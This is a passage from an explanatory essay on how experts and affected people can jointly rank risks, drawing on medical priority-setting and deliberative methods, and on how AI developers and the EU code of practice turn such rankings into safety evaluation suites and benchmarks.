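4. The group discusses the risks and tries to agree on a ranking, though nobody has to accept it.
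5. Everyone ranks the risks again in private.

The comparison in the third step can reveal mistakes. Someone who says deaths matter most but ranks a risk that kills nobody near the top may have misread a summary. Or they may care about something they hadn't mentioned, and can change their answer about the features instead of their ranking.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers. The two ways of ranking gave reasonably consistent results, and most participants were satisfied with their group's decisions. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end, where 1 means identical rankings. Participants' rankings were similar even though they did not always agree about which features mattered most. Both agreement and consistency were lower for one set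 of risks.

The rise in agreement is hard to interpret because participants may have learned from each other or gone along with the group. The group's ranking predicted their final private rankings about twice as strongly as their own first rankings did. The participants were also professionals, not pupils or parents, so the test does not show what happens when experts and affected people rank risks together.

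Later studies used members of the public. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports that agreement also rose among five groups in China, who ranked ten environmental hazards. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a nationally representative American survey about threats such as disasters and terrorism. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias, but they took more effort. Participants in workshops on these threats spent five or six hours and were paid $100. Such small groups also cannot represent a country.

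The method's main weakness is that experts frame the problem before anyone else takes part. The Centerville summaries left out parents' distress when their children were injured and their worry when their children were exposed to a danger. Fischhoff and Willis acknowledge that such choices can affect the priorities. Similarly, Konisky found that apparently minor differences in design could greatly change the rankings in the state and local environmental projects.

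An AI developer could easily repeat the omission. If its summary of a companion chatbot's risks gave only the expected injuries and deaths, participants would learn nothing about users' grief when a company discontinues a companion. The simplest remedy is to ask affected people which features of a risk matter before experts write the summaries. Experts would still have to supply the numbers, which is harder without accident statistics like those for school buses.

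### Agreeing a top ten in medicine

Medical researchers have more experience bringing experts and affected people together. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. Crocker, Moore and colleagues report in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* that more than 150 of the Alliance's partnerships have published their priorities.

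*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, by Staley, Crowe and colleagues, describes how these partnerships choose research questions. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians surveys people about what they want research to answer. The organisers combine the replies into 40 to 70 questions, and a second survey reduces these to 20 or 30. They also remove any question that existing research has already answered. A final workshop agrees on a top ten. *Ethics and health research priority setting* adds that the workshops have 12 to 30 participants, and that the second survey gives patients' and carers' answers the same weight as clinicians'.

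The Alliance excludes drug companies, as well as researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers. A similar rule for AI would exclude developers and most academics. It would also be hard to find an equivalent for clinicians, because doctors who know the science of arthritis also meet people who have it, whereas many AI researchers rarely meet anyone their systems have harmed. Employment lawyers, teachers and therapists might come closer for some harms, but they would know little about biological weapons.

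In a Dutch partnership on childhood arthritis, five patients, five parents and ten clinicians attended the final workshop, and all 20 accepted the resulting list. *Dutch patients, caregivers and healthcare professionals generate first nationwide research agenda* reports that this list included six of the ten questions that patients had ranked highest in the earlier survey, six of the parents' ten and eight of the clinicians' ten. Clinicians may have had more influence, but they were also half the participants, while patients and parents had separate lists and were each a quarter of the participants.

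The ninth question was added to the list because one young adult patient argued that it was the children's top priority. The children had taken part only in separate focus groups, so their main concern might have been left out if that patient had missed the meeting.

Persuasive speakers can also distort the result. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, interviewed 30 people involved in the same project. Most were happy with how the group treated them, but some said a few members had pushed their own views disproportionately hard. Some patients and clinicians also doubted that parents could speak for teenagers, whose views often differ from their parents'. An AI company that invited parents to discuss the risks of companion chatbots would face the same doubt.

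Organisers can change the meaning of people's submissions before any workshop takes place. Madden and Morley (2016), in *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership*, describe a project on pressure ulcers, which are wounds that develop when someone sits or lies in one position for too long. The organisers wanted questions that a randomised trial could answer, but many people sent in stories. One woman wrote that her husband's ulcer had bled for years and always got worse when he went into respite care. The organisers suggested that her story raised questions such as how effective a particular dressing was. When they telephoned her, she was interested in those questions, but she mainly wanted to know how to make the ulcer heal.

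Madden and Morley checked their interpretations carefully and recorded the woman's concern about respite care separately, but it did not fit the kind of question the project was designed to rank. A developer that asks affected people for "testable" AI risks could miss concerns in a similar way. If users complain that a moderation system bans them and gives them nobody to appeal to, the developer might turn this into a test of how often the system makes mistakes. The test would be useful, but lowering the error rate would still leave users with nobody to appeal to.

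The project also struggled to include the frail older people most likely to have pressure ulcers. When the organisers visited care homes, residents were willing to chat, but most did not want to deal with the ethics paperwork, and those at risk had more immediate health problems. Madden and Morley cite a Canadian trial in which involving patients increased agreement between patients and professionals but made the process slower and more expensive.

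A careful process may still have little influence. Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people familiar with 25 of the Alliance's partnerships, and found that nobody had formally audited how many of the chosen questions received funding. In the partnership on chronic Lyme disease, the patient organisation could not persuade any clinical researchers to join the steering group. Seven years later, no research in Britain had addressed the partnership's priorities. Questions seemed more likely to lead to research when the partners had committed to acting on them.

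### Delphi panels with more than one group

Confident speakers have less influence in a Delphi survey because it is anonymous. Organisers can put everyone in one mixed panel or run a separate panel for each group. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, describes examples of both. A mixed panel is simpler, but its average depends on how many people from each group reply and can hide disagreement between the groups.

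In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when separate panels see each other's answers. In three surveys about surgery, patients and health professionals scored the importance of items, such as possible outcomes of an operation, from 1 to 9. In the second round, about half of the participants saw only their own group's first-round scores, and the rest also saw the other group's scores, shown separately. The table shows who took part in the first round and how far the groups agreed in that round.

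| Type of surgery | Patients | Professionals | Items in both groups' top tens | Agreement on which items to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 97 | 98 | 5 | 67% |
| Breast reconstruction | 215 | 88 | 9 | 91% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 185 | 126 | 4 | 67% |

After the second round, patients and professionals agreed on 65% to 82% of items, depending on the survey, when they had seen only their own group's scores, and on 74% to 94% when they had seen both groups' scores. Those who saw both did not change their answers more often or by larger amounts. The two kinds of feedback produced somewhat different lists, with 3% to 22% of items kept under one but not the other.

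More agreement does not necessarily mean better priorities. Brookes and colleagues point out that a list like this has no correct answer to measure accuracy against. The groups may have agreed more because each learned something from the other, or because patients deferred to their surgeons. Measuring how far each group moved towards the other would help to show which happened, since if patients deferred, most of the movement would be theirs.

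The Delphi study of AI risks could have used the same design, with a second panel of people who had experienced the harms. Anonymity would suit people who cannot safely speak in public, such as data labellers who risk prosecution for being queer. But a second panel could easily be as narrow as the first. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* (Barrington, Young and Williamson, 2021) reviewed medical studies that included patients and found that few reported much about who the patients were or translated the surveys into local languages.

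### Giving each group a weight

The most direct way to combine two rankings is to average the groups' scores, weighted by how much each group should count. Suppose experts and affected people score three harms from 1 to 10 for how much priority each harm deserves. (These invented scores are separate from the severity scores in the earlier example.) Experts give bioweapon assistance a 9, and affected people give it a 5. If the experts' weight is *w*, between 0 and 1, and the affected people's weight is 1 − *w*, the combined score is 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 + 4*w*.

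| Harm | Experts' score | Affected people's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon assistance | 9 | 5 | 5 + 4*w* |
| Biased hiring software | 4 | 7 | 7 − 3*w* |
| Self-harm encouraged by a chatbot | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5*w* |

Two harms swap places in the ranking at the value of *w* where their combined scores are equal. As *w* increases, bioweapon assistance overtakes biased hiring when 5 + 4*w* = 7 − 3*w*, which gives *w* = 2/7. It overtakes the chatbot at *w* = 1/3, and biased hiring overtakes the chatbot at *w* = 1/2.

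| Experts' weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Chatbot | Hiring | Bioweapon |
| Between 2/7 and 1/3 | Chatbot | Bioweapon | Hiring |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Bioweapon | Chatbot | Hiring |
| Above 1/2 | Bioweapon | Hiring | Chatbot |

An organisation that runs a mixed panel also weights each group's scores, even if it never chooses the weights, because a simple average counts each group in proportion to its share of the participants. In the first round of the three surgery surveys, professionals made up 50.3%, 29.0% and 40.5% of the participants. If experts made up those shares of three mixed panels scoring these AI harms, simple averages would put the harms in three different orders, even though the panels differed only in how many people from each group had replied.

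Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. With *w* at 1/2, the bioweapon scores 7 and the other two harms tie at 5.5. The bioweapon ranks first because the experts used more of the scale. They scored it six points above the chatbot, while the affected people scored it only three points below. If the organisers used only each group's order, all three harms would tie, because the two orders are exact opposites. The size of the gaps between scores may reflect how strongly people feel, or just a habit of avoiding extreme scores.

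Another method keeps any harm that either group scores at 7 or more. This rule keeps all three harms, whereas requiring a combined score of at least 7 could remove them all. The bioweapon's combined score reaches 7 only if the experts' weight is at least 1/2, the chatbot's only if that weight is 1/5 or less, and the hiring software's only if it is zero. If the experts' weight is between 1/5 and 1/2, all three harms are removed, even though the experts gave the bioweapon a 9 and the affected people gave the chatbot an 8.

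The either-group rule keeps a harm on the list if it matters greatly to one group, but it does not determine which harm to tackle first. In this example it removes nothing from the list, and adding more groups would tend to make the list longer. The rule is more useful for deciding which harms an organisation must not ignore.

Both rules also give people reasons to exaggerate. Suppose the weights are equal and the affected people want the chatbot to come first. If they score the bioweapon at 1 instead of 5 and the chatbot at 10 instead of 8, the chatbot's combined score rises to 6.5 and the bioweapon's falls to 5. The experts could do the same in reverse, and the scores would soon be a poor guide to what either group believed. Under the either-group rule, marking down the bioweapon would achieve nothing, because the experts' 9 would keep it on the list. But a group could put every harm it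 wanted on the list by scoring each one at 7.

Organisers can limit exaggeration by giving everyone a fixed number of points to divide among the harms, so that extra points for one harm leave fewer for the rest. A fixed total also helps when people give high scores honestly. When participants in the pressure ulcer project were asked in a survey not to rate everything as very important, one replied that this was "difficult when they are!", and participants rated most questions as above average in importance.

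Weights can also apply to the features of a risk instead of to groups of people. Fischhoff and Willis ranked five of the Centerville risks using four sets of weights, each representing a person with different values. The table shows the resulting ranks, with 1 as the greatest concern.

| Risk to pupils | Deaths only | Deaths and serious illness or injury | Less serious illness and injury as well | Qualities such as control and uncertainty as well |
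|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common infections | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Common infections | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Intentional injury by others | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lead poisoning | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The school could safely put less common infections near the top and lead poisoning near the bottom, since people with all four sets of values would roughly agree. But common infections range from second place to last place, depending on the values used. A developer could run the same check on its own list before arguing about weights. If a harm stays near the top under every reasonable set of weights, the choice of weights matters little for that harm, and people can spend their time on the harms whose ranks change.

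### Separating facts, values and definitions

In structured disagreement, organisers try to find out why two groups disagree before combining their rankings, because a weighted average does not show the reasons. They first check whether the groups mean the same thing by each harm, then whether they believe the same facts about it. If the groups still disagree once they share definitions and facts, the difference is probably about values, and the organisers report both rankings.

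In the invented example, a facilitator might find that the experts counted only deaths when they scored chatbot self-harm, while the affected people also counted injuries and severe distress. Once both groups use the broader definition, the experts raise their score from 3 to 5. Both groups then read the same evidence about what each harm could do. The affected people, who had not realised how far a biological attack could spread beyond its first victims, raise their bioweapon score from 5 to 7.

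The combined scores would now be 7 + 2*w* for the bioweapon, 7 − 3*w* for biased hiring and 8 − 3*w* for the chatbot. Both groups put the chatbot above biased hiring, so no weight can reverse that order. The bioweapon comes first if the experts' weight is more than 1/5. Before the discussion, the order changed at three weights. The only serious dispute left is whether the bioweapon or the chatbot should come first, and the organisation can publish both answers and explain which it chose.

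Disagreements about how to rank risks can be about facts even when they look like differences in values. In 2012, 26 members of the public used the Carnegie Mellon method to rank ten threats to the United States. One group ranked a terrorist nuclear bomb first and another ranked it sixth. Their discussions showed that they disagreed about how likely such an attack was. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others that weapons technology always advances and someone would eventually use one. Reporting their disagreement as a difference in values would have been wrong, although no available evidence could have settled it. The organisers could instead have shown how the ranking changed with the estimated probability of an attack.

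In the school study, by contrast, the risk managers differed over which features of a risk mattered most but still produced similar rankings. An organisation does not need to resolve such differences in values if they lead to the same priorities.

If Kahan and colleagues are right, some participants will reject evidence that does not suit their values. A score that stays the same after a participant sees a risk estimate could therefore reflect either their values or disbelief in the estimate. Organisers can instead ask, for example, how serious the harm would be if the estimate were correct. Someone who doubts the estimate can still answer, and organisers will learn more about that person's values than they would from a general score.

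Organisers also gain power by deciding what kind of disagreement there is. If they treat every low score for bioweapons as a misunderstanding, they can keep explaining until affected people give the answer the experts want. So each group should be able to correct the organisers' account of why it disagrees, and experts should have to reconsider their scores too, as they did over the definition of self-harm in the example. Less evidence supports this approach than deliberative ranking or parallel Delphi panels, but organisers could add it to either.

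### Public input at AI companies

The clearest recent example from an AI company is OpenAI's consultation on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for the models, with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI had already run pilot studies with a similar number of people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

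Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not read the rules or rank harms. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for patterns in where the two rankings differed.

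People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned the limits of acceptable speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures public support for the rules only indirectly. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that applied the rules had previously learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted them. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that training. Different prompts could also have produced a different figure.

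OpenAI turned some of the disagreements from the consultation into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others because of its principles or practical difficulties. It also published the data so that outsiders can look for patterns it missed. A researcher who read people's comments concluded that, in one conversation, they would want the model to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal. The automated analysis had missed this, which is a good reason not to rely only on averages when the subject is self-harm.

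OpenAI kept control of the decisions, however. It said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that take precedence. The company explained this partly by saying that people judging one answer at a time cannot see dangers that arise at scale, such as mass political manipulation. That concern is reasonable, but it could justify overruling almost any preference. OpenAI did not ask participants whether knowing about the danger would change their minds, or check that its final proposals matched what they had meant. It could have addressed both problems by sending the proposals and its reasons back to the same 1,000 people.

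The participants were also members of the public who were not selected for having been harmed by AI, and all of them had to be able to read English. The results are therefore little evidence of how grieving families or rejected job applicants would rank harms. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A survey is a weak form of control when the company it is meant to influence chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on.

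*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 AI projects, mostly public, civic and humanitarian, in which affected people or frontline workers had a documented way to influence decisions. They most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped to develop or train the model. This is fairly encouraging for harm taxonomies, because people who help to define problems and evaluate systems can affect which harms a project looks for. But the projects were concentrated in a few countries, and the searches relied mainly on English and German sources.

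Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultations that make a decision look legitimate without letting participants affect it. Mushkani's catalogue excludes projects where people had no documented influence, so it cannot be used to estimate how common this is. A company could make its consultation easier to judge by publishing its ranking of harms before asking anyone else. Outsiders could then see which harms changed rank afterwards, and if none did, the company would have to explain why.

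## Turning priorities into an evaluation suite

An agreed ranking of harms changes nothing until someone turns it into tests and acts on the results. The developer has to decide which risks to test for, who writes the tests, who judges the system's answers, how many tests each harm gets and when to replace them. Any of these decisions can undo the ranking. For example, if affected people rank self-harm linked to chatbots as the top risk, but the people who judge a chatbot's answers see nothing wrong with them, the chatbot will pass.

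### Which risks developers have to test for

In the European Union, the law partly determines which risks developers test for. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risks", and these companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But those companies make the most advanced models, which many other companies build products on.

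*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) describes a consultation with nearly 1,000 stakeholders from companies, universities and civil society. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting. The experts received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

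The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation.

The third draft put discrimination on a list of optional risks, along with threats to privacy, free expression, the environment and democratic processes. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, write that it had been a compulsory risk until then. Torchio and Goodger think the second draft had already made it optional. But Lazaro Cabrera and Harris belonged to the drafting group, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin also dates the downgrading of fundamental rights to the third draft.

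The drafters relied on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They took this to mean that a compulsory risk had to result from such capabilities. Only a very capable model can help someone design a weapon, but quite a basic model can discriminate. The drafters also argued that companies building products on a model should be responsible for the products' effects on people's rights, because the model's developer can't know about every use. They thought other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with the optional risks, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief from a digital rights group.

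The AI Act's lead negotiators objected in a public letter to the Commission. They argued, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explain, that a risk can be systemic simply because so many people use a model. On this reading, a model's capabilities help determine whether its developer has extra duties, but not which harms those duties cover. CDT added that the Act gives harmful bias as an example of a systemic risk. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. If that result holds more widely, discrimination would meet even the drafters' test.

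Some companies disliked the list too. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* objected to the selected risks. It welcomed regular updates to the code, arguing that these would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, like the hiring software in the earlier example, as a high-risk use, so the company that sells it has duties of its own. But CDT points out that those duties cover only the risks the company can reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may be unable to remove it. The third draft also left sexual images made without consent optional, which is easier to defend because, from December 2026, the AI Act itself bans AI systems that generate them.

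Consulting nearly 1,000 stakeholders is not the same as consulting the people affected. Campaign groups argued for including discrimination, and many rejected job applicants would probably welcome that. But the groups have their own expertise, funders and legal strategies, and their submissions don't show how rejected applicants would rank discrimination relative to cyberattacks. Influence was also uneven. Torchio and Goodger cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission.

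The final code, published in July 2025, was a compromise. Gilbert + Tobin explain that developers must always assess the same four risks and must also list any others that could be systemic. They must consider factors such as whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, how fast it could materialise and whether the damage would be reversible. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the types of risk they must consider include threats to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger therefore describe the final code as having no tiers. That is true in that developers can't ignore any type of risk altogether, but only four risks are certain to get a full assessment.

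Biased hiring could easily qualify under these factors, because one biased model could affect applicants at thousands of employers. But a developer could also conclude that the risk is too small or that employers can correct it. The case for listing the companion chatbot is slightly clearer, since Torchio and Goodger mention mental health among the risks developers must consider. In both cases, the company that would have to pay for the tests is the first to judge whether they are necessary.

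The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, it sent developers its first requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports. (Mätzler's firm represents AI companies.)

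The Commission now seems to take a broader view than the drafters did. It named "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside the other four, in a statement quoted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). The drafting chairs had urged the Commission to say that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The dispute will matter most when a developer reports that it looked for systemic risks to people's rights and found none, because the AI Office will then have to decide whether to accept that finding.

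Developers also set their own criteria, which can be narrower. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is net new if people could not have caused it in the same way with earlier tools.

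Help with a biological weapon meets these criteria, but biased hiring does not, because employers discriminated long before they had AI. The chatbot would probably fail on severity, since it harms people one at a time. OpenAI can still test for both under other policies, but neither harm counts towards this framework's thresholds. Requiring a harm to be measurable also favours harms that already have good tests, so harms that were neglected in the past are more likely to be left out again.

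### Who writes the tests

Many developers and researchers rely on benchmarks, which are published sets of tests with a standard scoring method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks with tests fixed in advance. Only 34% stated which risks they left out. A user who sees a high score on one of the others could easily assume that the benchmark covers more risks than it does.

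Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that these omissions follow a pattern because the teams that write the standard benchmarks mostly work in English with American or British law in mind, and so tend to miss harms that arise elsewhere. He compares this to pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More careful testing on the original group would not have revealed the problem.

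In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave 75 harmful requests from an English benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model classified the answers, labeling none unsafe in English and 35 of 375 (9.3%) unsafe in the other languages.

The result is suggestive but uncertain. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, and the 375 answers came from only 75 different requests, so they are weaker evidence than 375 separate tests would be. The English tests found no failures in 75 attempts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. More importantly, translating an English list can show that a model handles the listed harms badly in Yoruba, but it cannot reveal harms that Yoruba speakers face and the list omits, which only people who know the setting are likely to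 notice.

UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages built from questions written by 155 African experts in various fields, comes closer to what Gaikwad wants. These experts know local conditions far better than a team in California does, but a Kenyan doctor may still know little about the work of a Kenyan data labeller. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) describe projects, such as Te Hiku Media's speech recognition for Māori, that go further by giving communities control of the technology itself. They warn that including people's voices in a dataset does not mean the resulting system serves them.

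A developer could combine these approaches for the companion chatbot. People who have used such chatbots during a crisis could write the opening messages, including slang and hints that an outsider would miss. Clinicians could then check whether the messages cover the main warning signs, and engineers could turn each one into a conversation of realistic length. The original writers should review the finished tests, because an editor trying to clarify a message such as "I've sorted out who gets the dog" may lose its meaning.

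Gaikwad also proposes that every benchmark come with a statement of which languages, legal systems and settings it represents and which it does not. For the chatbot, the statement might read "English only, adults only, no voice conversations, no conversations lasting more than a day". Writing this would take almost no effort. It would not fill those gaps, but a regulator who read it would know that a good score is no evidence that the chatbot is safe for teenagers.

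### Whose labels count

Many tests need people to judge whether an answer is harmful, and different groups judge differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a comment toxic.

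The same raters can be stricter than others about some posts and more lenient about others. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A developer therefore can't correct for raters' backgrounds by adjusting their ratings by a fixed amount. Both studies used posts written by people, so the differences could be larger or smaller for a chatbot's answers.

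Suppose 100 raters judge one answer from the companion chatbot. Ninety come from the general public, and ten have had a mental health crisis while using a chatbot.

| Raters | Number | Call the answer harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Affected people | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Everyone | 100 | 26 | 26% |

If the developer goes by the majority of all 100 raters, the answer passes. Recruiting more affected people would change that result only if they made up more than half of the panel, assuming both groups kept voting in the same proportions. Giving the two groups equal weight, whatever their size, would produce a tie.

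The developer could instead fail any answer that a majority of either group calls harmful. This rule catches the answer in the example, but with only ten affected raters it will also produce false alarms. If 30% of all affected people would object to an answer, a majority of a random panel of ten would still object about 5% of the time. Across 1,000 such answers, nearly 50 would fail by chance. A panel of 30 or 40 would make far fewer of these mistakes, or the developer could ask a second panel to review the answers that only one group rejected.

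In practice, a benchmark might leave this answer out. Two raters picked at random from the 100 would agree about it only 61% of the time, and developers often treat low agreement as a sign of a bad test. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality* that 94% of the benchmarks in Yu's review disclosed uncertainty about their labels and often handled it by excluding borderline cases. This makes the labels more consistent but also removes the cases where affected people see a harm that others miss.

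Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. The interviewees had different views on whether disagreement about what is harmful is a fault. One had worked on mental health and found that even clinicians struggled to agree on what was harmful, so he organised group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their judgments closer together. Another thought disagreement was part of the subject, because the stereotypes that matter in Western countries may differ from those that matter elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views.

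Discussion can resolve some disagreements between raters but may not resolve others. If two clinicians disagree because one missed a reference to an overdose, discussion should resolve it. If they disagree about whether a chatbot should ever discuss suicide without urging the user to call a helpline, discussion may only show which of them is more persuasive. Developers can distinguish these cases more easily if raters explain their labels. When a disagreement remains, developers should publish the results for each group of raters separately.

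Affected people are not always the best judges of test results. Only a biologist can tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Tests for bias in hiring software may need no raters, since the developer can compare the software's scores for matched applications from men and women. For the chatbot, clinicians may be better at identifying dangerous answers, and former users at identifying answers that would have made them feel worse.

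How raters answer matters as well as who they are. Yu and colleagues found that of 210 benchmarks, 79% relied mainly on yes-or-no results and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Of those 36, 14 included a principled reason for their levels. On a yes-or-no scale, a tactless reply and an encouragement to suicide both count as one failure, so the final score doesn't reflect any earlier judgments of severity.

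### How many tests each harm gets

A developer can use the priority scores to decide how many tests to run for each harm. In the earlier example of combining rankings, equal weights produced a score of 7 for bioweapon assistance and 5.5 for each of the other two harms. Suppose the developer can run 1,000 tests. It assigns 150 to each harm, so that all three stay in the suite, and divides the remaining 550 in proportion to the scores. Bioweapon assistance gets about 214 of those 550 tests, and the other two harms get about 168 each.

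| Harm | Combined score | Minimum | Share of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon assistance | 7 | 150 | 214 | 364 |
| Biased hiring software | 5.5 | 150 | 168 | 318 |
| Self-harm encouraged by a chatbot | 5.5 | 150 | 168 | 318 |

The minimum makes little difference here, because dividing all 1,000 tests in proportion to the scores would have given 389, 306 and 306. It matters more when a harm has a very low score. With scores of 9, 8 and 1, the last harm would get 56 tests without the minimum and 181 with it.

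A minimum also lets anyone get more tests for a harm by splitting it into several entries. If the taxonomy listed biased hiring separately for sex, race and disability and divided its score equally among them, each entry would get its own minimum of 150 tests. Hiring would then receive about 526 tests, and the chatbot would fall to 226. The developer should therefore set minimums for broad harms before dividing them up.

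But a harm's priority is a poor guide to how many tests it needs. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1% of relevant conversations, 318 random tests have about a 4% chance of finding no failures, which is tolerable. If it does so in 0.1% of them, that chance rises to about 73%. A popular chatbot could have thousands of these conversations a day, so even the lower rate would harm people regularly. At that rate, the developer would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

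Small biases are even harder to detect. Suppose again that hiring software cuts women's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. A simple comparison of separate applications would need about 13,500 from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matched pairs of applications could greatly reduce that number, and they cost very little to run. A bioweapon test might take a specialist several hours to write and mark. It would therefore be more useful to set a budget in money or expert hours than in numbers of tests, and to use the priority scores to choose which harms to test for when the budget can't cover them all.

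Real use can also guide the allocation. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused about 98% of self-harm requests and 95% of requests for hateful content. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a large collection of chatbot conversations, so the model would answer about 7 hateful requests and 1 self-harm request per 100,000 queries.

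These figures would be misleading for the companion chatbot, whose users probably talk about self-harm far more often than users of a general chatbot do. They also leave out severity, and answering one self-harm request badly could easily do more damage than answering seven hateful ones badly. And if the people who set the priority scores already considered frequency, multiplying by it would count it twice.

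### Keeping the tests up to date

Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, people find new uses for them and language changes. The five developers Li and colleagues interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026 knew this, but only one regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. Updating takes time and new data, and they had little reason to do it. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether anyone was using it.

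The interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their systems. They relied on internal tests that changed constantly in response to user feedback, conversation logs and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Five people recruited partly through the researchers' contacts can't represent the whole field. But if this pattern is common, improving public benchmarks will affect products less than supporters hope, and affected people would need some influence over the internal tests, which companies rarely share.

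Publishing a test can also make it less valid, because developers may train new models on it, by accident or otherwise. One interviewee thought a test was valid only until he shared it with someone, and gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. Keeping tests private is harder when communities write them, since members will want to see how a company uses their work. One solution is to publish a sample and have an independent body hold the rest, with community members among those who can inspect it.

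A developer could use new complaints to decide when to write new tests. It could rerun the method behind the Reddit taxonomy every few months. Gilbert + Tobin note that the EU code's suggested ways of monitoring a model after release include user reports, public forums and community-driven evaluations. In August 2026, the AI Office opened a tool for people and organisations to report suspected breaches of the AI Act by companies it supervises, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But breaches of the law are a much narrower category than harms, so someone grieving for a discontinued AI companion may have nothing to report.

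A simple rule could combine the number of complaints with their severity. One credible report of a death or serious injury would require an immediate investigation, while less serious complaints would require one when they passed a certain rate, which should be relative to the number of users. Five complaints from 50,000 Yoruba speakers is twice the rate of fifty complaints from a million English speakers, but a developer looking only at totals would investigate the English complaints first.

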